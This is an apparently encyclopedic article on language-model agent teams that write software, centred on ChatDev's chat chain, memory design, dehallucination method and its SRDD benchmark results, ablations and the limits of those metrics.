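# ChatDev and other teams of language-model agents that write software

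## What an agent team for software is, and what it is compared with

An agent team for software is a set of language-model programs that divide the work of writing an application. One copy of the model acts as designer, another as programmer, and another as tester, and they pass text and code to each other until the program is finished. Researchers began building such teams in 2023. The best known is ChatDev, a simulated company whose agents write a program by conversation. In MetaGPT, from the same year, the agents exchange documents instead. Both try to produce a complete working program from a written description of what someone wants, which is called end-to-end software development. It is an open question whether a team does this more reliably than one model given one prompt, and at what cost.

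### Tokens and context windows

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, produces the next one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's context window is the fixed maximum number of tokens it can take into account, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any program files and the answer itself. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the window as about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3, 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 3 Opus. They judged 8,000 too small for an agent that works over many turns.

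Tokens also determine cost, because companies that sell access to models charge for each input and output token. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation every time. If each message is 500 tokens long, twenty messages make 10,000 tokens of output but require 95,000 tokens of input, because the model must process all the earlier messages before it writes each new one. Doubling the conversation to forty messages raises the input to 390,000 tokens, about four times as much.

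Not all studies count tokens the same way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the cost of a dialogue as the total length of its messages, which is 10,000 tokens for the twenty-message example. The billed input and output would total 105,000 tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

### Agents, roles and the first pairs

A bare model answers a request and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop, with standing instructions, a memory of what has happened and often tools such as a code runner. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024) divides an agent into six parts: the model, an objective, memory, perception of incoming information, actions, and reflection on the results. In a coding agent, for example, the model writes a file, the surrounding software runs it and adds the error message to the memory, and the model uses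 that message to correct the file.

A role prompt is the standing instruction that gives an agent a job. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, built one of the earliest agent teams for software from an analyst, a coder and a tester. Each role prompt described the agent's job, the rest of the team and the user's requirement. All three agents ran on the same backbone model, GPT-3.5, so they differed only in the text they received. A multi-agent framework is the software that coordinates such a team. It splits the job and handles orchestration, which means deciding which agent acts next and what information it gets.

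ChatDev builds on the role-playing pair, which comes from *CAMEL*, a 2023 conference paper by Li, Hammoud and colleagues. In the paper's worked example, a person wants a trading bot for the stock market and picks two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A helper agent turns the idea into a specific task, which is to monitor social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trade on them. The trader agent then gives one instruction at a time, starting with installing the necessary libraries, and the programmer agent replies with a solution and asks for the next instruction. People write prompts only at the start, and after that each agent's output serves as the other's prompt.

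This went wrong in ways that shaped later designs. Agents swapped roles, repeated the instruction back, promised work without doing any, or got stuck exchanging thanks and goodbyes. The prompts therefore contain rules such as "Never flip roles!", and Li and colleagues limited each conversation to 40 messages because cost grows with the square of the conversation's length.

They also compared the pair with a single answer from the same model on 100 general tasks. Human judges preferred the pair's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%. That margin probably overstates the pair's advantage, because GPT-4, a stronger model, first condensed each conversation into the solution the judges saw.

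Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of agents that generate code and found none from 2022, 11 from 2023 and 42 from 2024.

### The waterfall model

Most of the early teams borrowed their organisation from the waterfall model, which divides a software project into requirements, design, coding and testing, done in that order. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a chain of handoffs between people. An analyst talks to the customer and then to the designer, developers work with the designer, and testers bring problems back to the developers.

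The waterfall model goes back to a 1970 paper by Winston Royce, who did not use that name. The online essay *The Waterfall Model* points out that many who cite Royce overlook his warning that the plain sequence "is risky and invites failure". Because testing comes last, the team may find a design fault only after it has written all the code.

Researchers copied the waterfall model anyway, because it has named roles, a fixed order of work, and phases that each end in a document that can serve as the message to the next agent. A design document also takes up far less of a context window than the discussion that produced it. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopted the model's phases because the language models of the time still struggled to turn a written request into working software in a single step. Agents can also go back a phase with little extra work, which weakens Royce's objection.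 In Dong and colleagues' team, the tester's report returns to the coder, and the two repeat the exchange until the tester reports no further problem or the rounds run out.

He and colleagues cite eight end-to-end systems that follow the waterfall model and two that follow agile development, in which a team builds the program in short repeated cycles. The choice of process seems to affect the results. Ha and colleagues ran 11 projects through waterfall, agile and a test-centred variant called the V-model, with four backbone models, for 132 runs in all. Waterfall was the most efficient, while agile produced the best code but used more computing resources. The study had no single-agent baseline, so its results can help someone choose a process for a team, but not decide whether to use a team.

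### Why split the work, and why not

Researchers give two main reasons for using a team. The first is that smaller subtasks are easier. A model asked to write a whole game in one answer must settle the features, the file structure and every line of code together, whereas Dong and colleagues' coder starts from a plan that the analyst has divided into pieces. The second is that another reader catches errors, which He and colleagues liken to code review, where a colleague inspects a change before it goes into the product. However, Rasheed and colleagues found a stated reason for using agents in only 29 of 114 studies.

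The second reader is a weaker safeguard than the analogy with human review suggests, because it is often the same model under a different role prompt and may well miss the same mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' team, the tester wrote its report by simulating the test in text, without running the code. A second reader can also make correct work wrong. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, traced 371 school arithmetic problems through one run of ChatEval, a team that discusses its answers. Between the first agent's answer and the final output, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

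Against teams stands, first of all, the loss of information between agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this as a short proof. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the message that one agent composes from *C* for the next. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

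I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A message cannot hold more about the right answer than the material behind it. If a customer wants a quiz game whose high scores survive a restart, and the design document mentions high scores but not the restart, a programmer agent that receives only the design has no way to recover the requirement.

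The proof compares the team with an ideal single agent that uses its whole context perfectly. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered contexts, and the inequality then no longer shows whether the single agent or the team has the advantage. A model may do better with a good summary than with a long transcript. The proof also covers only messages made from *C*. An agent that runs the program and reports a crash adds information that is not in *C*, though a single agent with a code runner could do the same. Tran and Kiela tested one agent against five kinds of team with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, on three families of models. The single agent did as well or better at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. The tasks were questions that require several linked facts, and none involved writing a program.

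The remaining objection is that teams use more tokens, since every message adds to the total. Qian and colleagues measured roughly three times as many tokens per program for ChatDev as for a simpler one-step tool. But some teams use fewer tokens than a single agent. Fu and colleagues compared six team designs with one tool-using agent on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. Three of the teams used between 1.27 and 4.34 times the single agent's tokens. The other three, including a version of CAMEL, used between a third and a half as many, but were less accurate. Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, by 79.7% to 76.65%, with 1.27 times the tokens. A single agent that works in many steps also repeatedly reprocesses its own history, so whether a team uses more tokens depends heavily on what it is compared with.

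### Three rivals to a team

The simplest baseline is single-model prompting, in which one model, with no assigned role, is asked for the whole program and answers once. This uses only the tokens of the request and the answer, but nothing checks whether the program runs.

GPT-Engineer, a 2023 tool by Anton Osika, is a single-agent system that writes software in one pass. It adds prepared instructions to the user's description and saves the model's output as a set of program files. Qian and colleagues used it as their single-agent baseline and describe its method as one-step reasoning. For comparison purposes, it is close to prompting a single model, despite being called an agent.

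SWE-agent, by contrast, is a single agent that Yang and colleagues built to fix reported problems in existing code over many steps. At each step, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one command, and the system runs the command and adds the output to the context. The commands search the project, show up to 100 lines of a file at a time, replace lines, or run programs. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file. To save context, the system shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each.

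SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 problems from real Python projects, at an average cost of $1.67 per solved problem. When the same model was given relevant files found by a search program and had to write the fix in a single attempt, it solved 2.67%, at an average of $0.13 per solved problem.

OpenHands is the same kind of system as SWE-agent. *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes OpenHands as a platform that gives agents code, command-line and browser tools. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts these open-ended agents with Agentless, which has the model locate a fault, repair it and validate the repair in a fixed sequence. Agentless falls between these agents and a waterfall team, because it has stages but no agents in conversation.

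If a team outperforms GPT-Engineer, which works in one round, the result shows that several rounds of work are better than one, but not that several roles are better than one agent, because a single agent such as SWE-agent can also write, run and repair code over many rounds.

As of late 2026, coding agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The 2023 and 2024 experiments used far weaker models, so their scores are better evidence about the designs than about what agents can do now.

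### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Some of the experiments score programs, and search through old ones, with a tool that needs a little arithmetic. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of them line up:

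cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In an invented example, a request for a countdown timer has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a timer program has (1, 2, 2), and a recipe program has (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9. For the request and the timer program, the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For the request and the recipe program, the top is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, and the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44.

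This calculation can score how well a program matches its request. Qian and colleagues use it this way, after removing comments from the code so that the programmer's own descriptions cannot raise the score. They call the score "cosine distance", although a higher number means a closer match. A high score doesn't show that a program is correct, since a timer that counts up instead of down could still score well. The same calculation can also be used to search a store of past work, by comparing a new request with every item and returning the items with the highest values.

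## ChatDev: a simulated company that writes a program by conversation

ChatDev arranges several role-playing pairs, taken from CAMEL, in a sequence. Each pair talks until it has settled one part of a software project, then passes its result to the next pair. The agents have the job titles of a small company: chief executive officer (CEO), chief product officer (CPO), chief technology officer (CTO), programmer, code reviewer and tester. In the original experiments, they all ran on GPT-3.5.

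The paper has two versions that differ in some details. The earlier version, *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (2023), reproduces parts of the agents' conversations about one request, "develop a gomoku game". In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the first to line up five wins. The conference version, which Qian and colleagues published in 2024, contains the formal definitions. Both describe ChatDev 1.0, the forerunner of OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026), a general platform for agent teams.

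### The chat chain

The conference version divides a project into design, coding and testing, and these three phases into five subtasks. In each subtask the agents talk in pairs. The instructor gives directions, and the assistant answers with text or code. The fixed sequence of these conversations is the chat chain. For the Gomoku game it runs like this:

| Subtask | Instructor and assistant | What the pair starts from | What it passes on |
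|---|---|---|---|
| Design | CEO and CPO, then CEO and CTO | The customer's sentence | "Desktop application" and "Python" |
| Code writing | CTO and programmer | The sentence and the design decisions | A first set of program files |
| Code completion | CTO and programmer | The files, and the name of one with a gap in it | Files with the gap filled |
| Code review | Reviewer and programmer | The latest files | Revised files |
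| System testing | Tester and programmer | The latest files and an error report | Repaired files |

The 2023 version has a fourth phase for documentation, and the released software still finishes with it.

Qian and colleagues define the chain formally. In slightly simplified notation, let C be the chain, P a phase, T a subtask, and D(I, A) the dialogue between an instructor I and an assistant A. Then

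C = ⟨P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ⟩

P = ⟨T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ⟩

T = τ(D(I, A))

D(I, A) = ⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩↺

The first two lines define the chain as an ordered list of phases, and each phase as an ordered list of subtasks. In the last line, the straight arrow stands for an instruction, the wavy arrow for a reply that offers a solution, and the loop sign for repeating the two until the agents agree. The symbol τ stands for extracting only the agreed solution from the dialogue. For the Gomoku game, n is 3, and the design phase has one subtask while coding and testing have two each.

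In this definition, no phase leads back to an earlier one. If the tester's conversation showed that the game should have been a web page, the chain could not return to the CEO. ChatDev's released code is a loop that reads a list of phases from a configuration file and runs them in order, so a user who wants a different process edits the list. The 2023 version could go back only by redeveloping the whole program, which it did when a program failed the maximum number of tests. Projects went through 1.40 development cycles on average.

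### How a conversation starts and stops

In the first conversation about the Gomoku game, the CEO and the CPO discuss what form the product should take. Like CAMEL, ChatDev prompts the two agents only at the start, a method that Li and colleagues named inception prompting. The prompts cover the subtask, the two roles, the available tools, the required message format, the condition for stopping and the behaviour to avoid.

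Winland's tutorial *Use ChatDev ChatChain for agent communication on IBM watsonx.ai* reprints the prompts for the CEO and the CTO. Each contains the agent's title and duties, the customer's request, and a requirement to respond to the other agent's instructions with a solution. Both prompts therefore give the agent the assistant's role, even though the CEO leads the conversation. The order of messages determines which agent leads. ChatDev's released code writes the opening instruction itself by filling a template with the request and the earlier decisions, then sends it to the assistant in the instructor's name.

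Qian and colleagues adopted inception prompting to prevent three of the failures that CAMEL's agents had shown. In the Gomoku project they would look like this:

- Role flipping: the programmer tells the CTO to write the game board, and the CTO tries to.
- Repeated instructions: the CTO asks for a function that detects five stones in a row, and the programmer answers that the game needs such a function.
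- Fake replies, which Li and colleagues call "flake replies": the programmer answers "I will implement the winning check" and writes no code.

These failures do more damage in a chain than in a single conversation, because each pair starts from whatever the previous pair produced. CAMEL's prompts forbid them and require every answer to begin with the word "Solution" and give something specific. CAMEL also ends any conversation in which the assistant gives an instruction. ChatDev's code halts with an error at the coding stage if the programmer's reply contains no program files. The prompts do not remove the problem entirely, and the 2023 version mentions agents that kept thanking each other after they had agreed.

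In the Gomoku conversation, the CPO proposed a desktop application because it would allow a visual, interactive game, and the CEO accepted. The opening template required them to finish with an end marker followed by the decision, and one of them did. In the conference version, the marker is the word SOLUTION in angle brackets. The assistant puts it at the start of its reply once the two have agreed, so that the software can identify the text to extract.

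A conversation can also end without agreement, because it is limited to ten rounds. If the conversation is about code, it also ends when two modifications in a row leave the program unchanged. This is a reasonable sign that the pair has run out of things to alter, but a weak sign that the program is correct, because the same thing happens when the reviewer overlooks a fault.

Sometimes the agents agree but leave out the marker. The 2023 version then runs a step called self-reflection, which starts a new, very short conversation about the old one. In the released code, an agent called the Counselor gives the CEO the full transcript and asks for only the conclusion. Self-reflection happened 1.24 times per project on average. If the conversation about the programming language still produces no answer, the code defaults to Python.

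Such summaries are not always faithful. In the printed excerpt from the Gomoku project, the agents also suggested extra features, including custom themes, avatars and special moves. The summary listed the last one as "Power-Ups and Special Moves", although nobody in the excerpt had mentioned power-ups.

### What passes from one conversation to the next

ChatDev's short-term memory is the dialogue within a phase. Write iₜ for the instructor's message in round *t*, aₜ for the assistant's reply, and Mₜ for the memory after that round. Then

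Mₜ = ⟨(i₁, a₁), (i₂, a₂), …, (iₜ, aₜ)⟩

iₜ₊₁ = I(Mₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ (iₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

In each round, the instructor reads everything exchanged so far and writes a new instruction. The assistant reads the same history plus the new instruction and replies. The system then adds both messages to the memory.

Long-term memory connects the phases, and it is much smaller. Let M⁽ʲ⁾ be the complete dialogue of phase *j*, and let L⁽ᵏ⁾ be the long-term memory after phase *k*. Then

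L⁽ᵏ⁾ = τ(M⁽¹⁾) ∪ τ(M⁽²⁾) ∪ … ∪ τ(M⁽ᵏ⁾)

and the opening instruction of phase *k* + 1 consists of L⁽ᵏ⁾ together with the prompt for the new phase. Only the extracted solutions go forward. The CEO's conversations with the CPO and the CTO shrink to "desktop application" and "Python", and the programmer never receives the reasons for either choice. In the released code this memory is a set of named fields, such as the task, the form of the product, the language and the current program. Each conversation reads the fields it needs and writes its result into one of them.

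Leaving the full project history out of each message mainly saves space in the context window. The 2023 experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 with a window of about 16,000 tokens, and the largest of the 70 projects produced 27,162 tokens of output, more than the window could have held. The average project had about 46 messages and 36,902 tokens of input. If every message had carried the full history, the input would have totaled somewhere between 125,000 and 260,000 tokens, depending on how many messages the model wrote and how many came from templates. Qian and colleagues also expected agents to concentrate better on a subtask when they had less text to read. For the same reason, the system keeps only the latest version of the code in memory, since the programmer agent might otherwise copy from older ones.

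The Gomoku project also shows a drawback of storing only the conclusion of a conversation. The CTO recommended Python with Pygame, a library for writing games, but only the word "Python" went into long-term memory, and the programmer then built the game with a different library, tkinter. This did no harm, since either library can draw a board, but any reason to prefer Pygame would have been lost in the same way.

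ChatDev copies the customer's original request into the prompt of every later conversation, so the programmer can still read a requirement that the design omits. This makes it less exposed to the loss described by Tran and Kiela's inequality than a team in which each agent sees only the previous agent's document. It does lose the alternatives that the agents considered and rejected, as well as earlier review comments. In the released code, each review comment starts a new conversation whose prompt contains the request, the design decisions and the current program but none of the earlier comments, so a reviewer can repeat a point that it raised two rounds before.

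### Communicative dehallucination

Once the design is settled, the CTO instructs the programmer to write the game in one or more files, starting by naming the main classes, the building blocks of the program. The programmer lists three, one for the board, one for the course of the game and one for the on-screen window. It then writes the code, which ChatDev extracts from the reply and saves as files. If the user has turned on the art option, a designer agent proposes pictures for the board and the players, and a separate image model draws them.

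The first draft has gaps, such as a Gomoku method that should report whether the game is over but contains only "pass", the Python statement that does nothing. Code completion is meant to fill such gaps. The released software searches every file for lines that contain only "pass", picks the first file that has one, and asks the programmer to finish that file. The search misses unfinished methods that return a made-up value, and it also picks up methods that the programmer left empty on purpose.

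Qian and colleagues class such gaps as coding hallucinations, along with missing imports and undiscovered bugs. A hallucination, in a language model, is output that looks plausible and is wrong. They attribute many of them to vague instructions. "Implement all unimplemented methods" does not tell the programmer which methods those are, and a model that lacks a detail tends to invent one. Their remedy, communicative dehallucination, changes the order of messages so that the assistant asks before it answers. The ordinary pattern is

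⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩↺

and the new one is

⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩↺, A ⇝ I⟩↺

The instructor still opens the conversation and the assistant still gives the final answer. In between, they reverse roles in a second loop, where the assistant asks for details and the instructor supplies them. The 2023 version has an earlier form of this idea, called "thought instruction".

The standard example is a missing dependency, a piece of code that the program needs and cannot find. When the Gomoku program first ran, it crashed because the main file used a class named GomokuGame that Python could not find. Under the ordinary pattern, the tester would pass on the error and ask for a repair, and the programmer might guess at a file name and import a file that does not exist. In the conversation shown in *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, the programmer first asks the tester to locate the cause. The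 tester answers that the class lacks an import or a definition, and only then tells the programmer to change the code. Naming the file that contains the class would have been a better answer, but the programmer now has one specific thing to repair.

This is at odds with CAMEL, in which Li and colleagues advised that the assistant should never ask questions because they can cause role flipping. ChatDev avoids that problem by scripting the reversal. The question comes from a fixed template, and in review and testing the software always schedules one conversation for the diagnosis and then another for the repair. The phrase "the assistant actively asks" therefore somewhat overstates the assistant's initiative, since the question comes whether or not the programmer is missing anything.

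How much the question helps depends on what the other agent knows. A tester with an error message has information the programmer lacked when it wrote the code, but a reviewer has the same files and usually runs on the same model, so its detailed answer may be another guess. The method also deals with one problem at a time. Under the review template, the reviewer gives only its highest-priority comment, so ten rounds can address about ten faults.

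### Code review and system testing

ChatDev checks the program in two ways. In code review, an agent reads the files without running them (static testing). In system testing, a real Python interpreter runs the program and reports any errors (dynamic testing).

The Gomoku reviewer found two unfinished methods, one for identifying the winner and one for detecting a full board. It told the programmer to check for five consecutive stones in a row, column or diagonal. The revised code in the paper has a loop for rows and a loop for columns but none for diagonals. The excerpts are shortened for print, so the complete program may have had the third loop. If it did not, the game would run normally and the interpreter would report no errors, but a player with five stones on a diagonal would not win. Someone reading the code carefully or trying out the game could catch that fault. The 2023 version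 acknowledges that an interpreter is poor at detecting fine-grained logic errors, and it lets the customer describe problems in ordinary language.

Code review and system testing found different faults in the 2023 experiments. Unimplemented methods accounted for 34.85% of the reviewers' comments, and missing imports for 19.70%. "Module not found" was by far the most common error in system testing, at 45.76%, followed by wrong use of a class's attributes and unknown options in a call, at 15.25% each. When an error report contains "module not found", an ordinary routine in ChatDev's released code reads the missing module's name and installs the package without calling a model, then logs the repair as the programmer's work.

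In Winland's tutorial, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick built a small bookshop website, and the review caught a fault that would have surfaced only when someone opened the site. The reviewer warned that the web framework looks for pages in a folder called "templates", which the project lacked, and the programmer moved the pages there. The reviewer got the name of the main file wrong, calling it app.py when the programmer had listed it as main.py.

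Review also uses the most tokens. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 small projects, from a Fibonacci calculator to a chess game, and counted the tokens used at each stage. Code review took 59.4% on average, while writing the first version of the code took 8.6% and design 2.4%. Testing conversations took place in only 12 of the 30 projects, where they used 10.3% of the tokens, or about 4% across all 30. Code completion occurred in 6 projects. Salim and Khatoonabadi attribute the missing stages to the agents' decisions about what to run. For completion, at least, a simpler explanation is that the search for "pass" found nothing because GPT-5 seldom left such a line in the code.

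Review uses many tokens because the agents resend the full program in every round. Suppose a program is 1,300 tokens long. In each round, the reviewer reads it, then the programmer reads it along with the reviewer's comment and writes it out again with the change. Over ten rounds, the agents read 26,000 tokens of code and write 13,000, even if each round changes only one line. In the measured review stage, 51.4% of tokens were input and 24.7% were output, which is close to this two-to-one ratio (the rest were GPT-5's internal reasoning). Salim and Khatoonabadi suggest sending less than the full code, or having a person check the program before review begins.

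### The finished files

After the tests, the agents write a list of the libraries the program needs and a user manual. Documentation used 20.1% of the tokens in the GPT-5 runs, and four fifths of those were input, mostly existing code that the agents had to read again. The user receives a folder with the program files, the two documents, the original request, the configuration files that define the company, and a replayable log of every conversation.

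According to the Gomoku manual, the customer should install the listed libraries, start the main file and click on empty cells until one player has five stones in a row. The list of six libraries includes Pygame, which the CTO had recommended but the printed code never uses, and omits the image library that the code apparently needs for its pictures. It also includes tkinter, which normally comes with Python and which Python's package installer cannot supply under that name, so the manual's installation command would probably fail. System testing would not have caught these errors, because the agents write the documents after the last test. In the 2023 experiments, half of the programs that failed to run did so because of problems with external libraries.

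## How ChatDev was first tested, and what its scores measure

The 2023 version of *Communicative Agents for Software Development* reports a test of ChatDev alone on 70 software requests. Each program took an average of 409.84 seconds and cost an average of $0.2967, which the paper summarizes as under seven minutes and less than one dollar. In the conference version of August 2024, Qian and colleagues assessed the programs' quality by comparing ChatDev with GPT-Engineer, which works in one pass, and MetaGPT, a team of agents that exchange documents. All three ran on GPT-3.5 with the same settings. Qian and colleagues created both the large set of software requests used in the comparison and the automatic method for scoring the results.

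### The requests

The test set, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), holds 1,200 short requests for small programs in five areas. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, counted 330 requests under Life, 270 under Game, 240 under Work, 210 under Education and 150 under Creation. The areas divide into 40 subcategories, averaging 30 requests each. A language model wrote much of the text, using existing software descriptions as examples, and Qian and colleagues then refined it by hand.

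The requests are easy to read but hard to test programs against, because they can be ambiguous. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary tool that should let its user "manage words". That could mean editing the entries or bookmarking them, so a tester cannot tell which program is right. The tasks are also small. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts SRDD among the datasets of small applications and games that do not represent real engineering work.

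### The four metrics

Since a request of this kind does not fix what the program must do, Qian and colleagues scored properties that a script can check without knowing. For a batch of programs:

completeness = share of programs that contain no placeholder code

executability = share of programs that compile and run

consistency = average cosine similarity between the request's embedding and the code's

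quality = completeness × executability × consistency

A placeholder marks something the programmer has left for later. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, describe the completeness check as a search for markers such as "pass" or "TODO" that scores each program 0 or 1, so a single marker makes the whole program incomplete. The ChatDev team's follow-up paper, *Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* (2023), mentions only "TODO" snippets in its definition.

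For ChatDev the arithmetic is

0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953.

A quality score of about 0.40 does not mean that 40% of the programs were good. Even if every program ran and none had a placeholder, the score would be only about 0.80, because consistency stays near that value. The share of programs that were both complete and able to run depends on how far the two kinds of failure overlap, so it can't be calculated as 0.5600 × 0.8800 = 0.4928. It would be 0.44 if every program that crashed was complete, and 0.56 if every complete program ran.

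### Results on GPT-3.5

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.5022 | 0.4834 | 0.5600 |
| Executability | 0.3583 | 0.4145 | 0.8800 |
| Consistency | 0.7887 | 0.7601 | 0.8021 |
| Quality | 0.1419 | 0.1523 | 0.3953 |
| Seconds per program | 15.6 | 154.0 | 148.2 |
| Tokens per program | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
| Code files | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Lines of code | 70 | 153 | 144 |

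ChatDev's quality score is 2.8 times GPT-Engineer's, mainly because ChatDev's programs started and most of GPT-Engineer's did not. ChatDev's executability score is 2.46 times as high, while its completeness and consistency scores are 1.12 and 1.02 times as high.

ChatDev's lead is also larger because the three parts of the score are multiplied rather than averaged. Qian and colleagues remark that averaging the parts gives similar trends, and the ranking does stay the same. But the averages are 0.55 for GPT-Engineer, 0.55 for MetaGPT and 0.75 for ChatDev, so ChatDev's lead over GPT-Engineer falls from 179% to 36%.

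Judges also compared the programs in pairs. GPT-4 preferred ChatDev's program to GPT-Engineer's in 77.08% of cases and to MetaGPT's in 57.08%. Human judges preferred it in 90.16% and 88.00% of cases, respectively. The human comparisons were shown in random order and the GPT-4 comparisons were corrected for position, so the order of presentation could not have favoured ChatDev. These votes are the only part of the original evaluation in which anyone judged a program as a whole, but they are probably not independent of the executability score, because someone who sees one program open and the other crash is likely to choose the one that opens, regardless of what it does. If GPT-4 saw only the code, and not whether the programs ran, that may also explain why it chose ChatDev's programs less often than the human judges did.

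ChatDev took 9.5 times as long as GPT-Engineer, used 3.2 times as many tokens, and produced about twice as much code. Qian and colleagues think the benefits outweigh "short-term concerns like time and economic costs". They consider it an advantage that the agents often add features nobody asked for, such as a graphical interface or a harder level in a game, though a customer might not.

For roughly the same number of tokens, a user could run GPT-Engineer three times and keep whichever program started. If each attempt had an independent 0.3583 chance of running, at least one of the three would run with probability

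1 − (1 − 0.3583)³ = 0.74,

against 0.88 for ChatDev. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, since some requests are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. Still, part of ChatDev's lead is of a kind that repetition can buy without any roles or conversations.

### Taking the system apart

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time and measures the results again. Qian and colleagues stopped the chat chain after each coding and testing step. They then ran the full chain without communicative dehallucination (the rule that the assistant asks questions before it answers) and, separately, without role prompts.

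| Version | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Stop after code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stop after code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full chain, including testing | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Full chain without dehallucination | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
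| Full chain without role prompts | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

Every completeness and executability figure here is a multiple of 0.005, which suggests that each row covers about 200 programs, not all 1,200. A difference of 0.015 would then correspond to three programs.

The most surprising result is in the first row. After code writing, before any review or testing, 77% of ChatDev's programs already run, compared with 36% of GPT-Engineer's. At that point ChatDev has only held its design conversations and made its first request for code, so about four fifths of its lead in executability comes from how it asks for the first draft. Quality rises from 0.1419 for GPT-Engineer to 0.3953 for ChatDev. The first draft accounts for 43% of that rise, code completion for 46%, review for 1% and testing for 9%. This breakdown is rough, because the two tables may not cover the same programs, but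 it suggests that review and testing add little.

Review seems to bring an especially small gain for the tokens it uses. It raised the quality score by 0.0027, although it used more tokens than any other stage in Salim and Khatoonabadi's GPT-5 runs. But a reviewer can find faults that do not stop a program from running, and fixing them would not change the quality score.

Completeness peaks at 0.6250 after the step designed to fill gaps, then falls to 0.5750 after review and 0.5600 after testing, a total drop of 13 programs in 200. Qian and colleagues nevertheless stress that quality rises at every step. The most likely cause of the drop is that a programmer agent asked to add or repair something writes a new method and leaves it empty. The programs may also be getting longer, which would make them more likely to contain a "pass" somewhere. If one method in twenty contains a "pass", harmless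 or not, a program with ten methods has a 60% chance of containing none, and a program with thirty methods has a 21% chance.

Without dehallucination, all three parts of the score fall. Completeness falls most, from 0.5600 to 0.4700, which is good evidence that the extra question helps with unfinished code, though executability falls by only 0.04. The printed quality score for this version, 0.3094, is slightly off, since the three parts multiply to 0.3152. The score without role prompts is also off (0.2212 printed, 0.2313 by multiplication), but neither error changes the ranking.

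Role prompts mattered more than any other part. Removing them cut executability from 0.8800 to 0.5800, and that drop alone would lower quality to 0.2605. Consistency also fell, to 0.7385, and no other removal changed it much. Qian and colleagues explain, based on the dialogues, that a programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces builds one, while a programmer without a role writes a command-line program, and that a reviewer told to look carefully for bugs gives more specific comments. This explains the missing graphical interfaces better than it explains the crashes, since a command-line program is usually simpler to run.

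The result of removing the agents' roles is better evidence about prompts than about cooperation between agents, though the ChatDev paper takes it as a sign of how much cooperation matters. The version without roles had the same number of agents and the same conversations in the same order. Only the agents' standing instructions changed, and a single model could also be told to build a graphical interface and check carefully for bugs. A test of cooperation would need to compare the team with one agent given all the role texts and the same number of rounds.

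### What the agents were repairing

The most common faults in the conversations were unimplemented methods in review and missing modules in testing, both small omissions. In the conference version, the next two test errors were NameError and ImportError, at 15.25% each. Python raises a NameError when code uses an undefined name and an ImportError when it cannot load something from another module. Once a program had run without errors, later changes seldom broke it.

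ChatDev's code completion step and the completeness score both check for placeholders, and its system testing step and the executability score both check that the program runs. Placeholders and programs that don't run are real faults, so it is legitimate to check for them. But a system that does so has an advantage on these scores over one that doesn't, and the size of that advantage doesn't show how well its programs meet users' requests.

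### What the scores miss

Take four invented versions of the Gomoku game, and suppose that the code of each has a similarity of 0.80 to the request.

| Program | Placeholder-free | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct game | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
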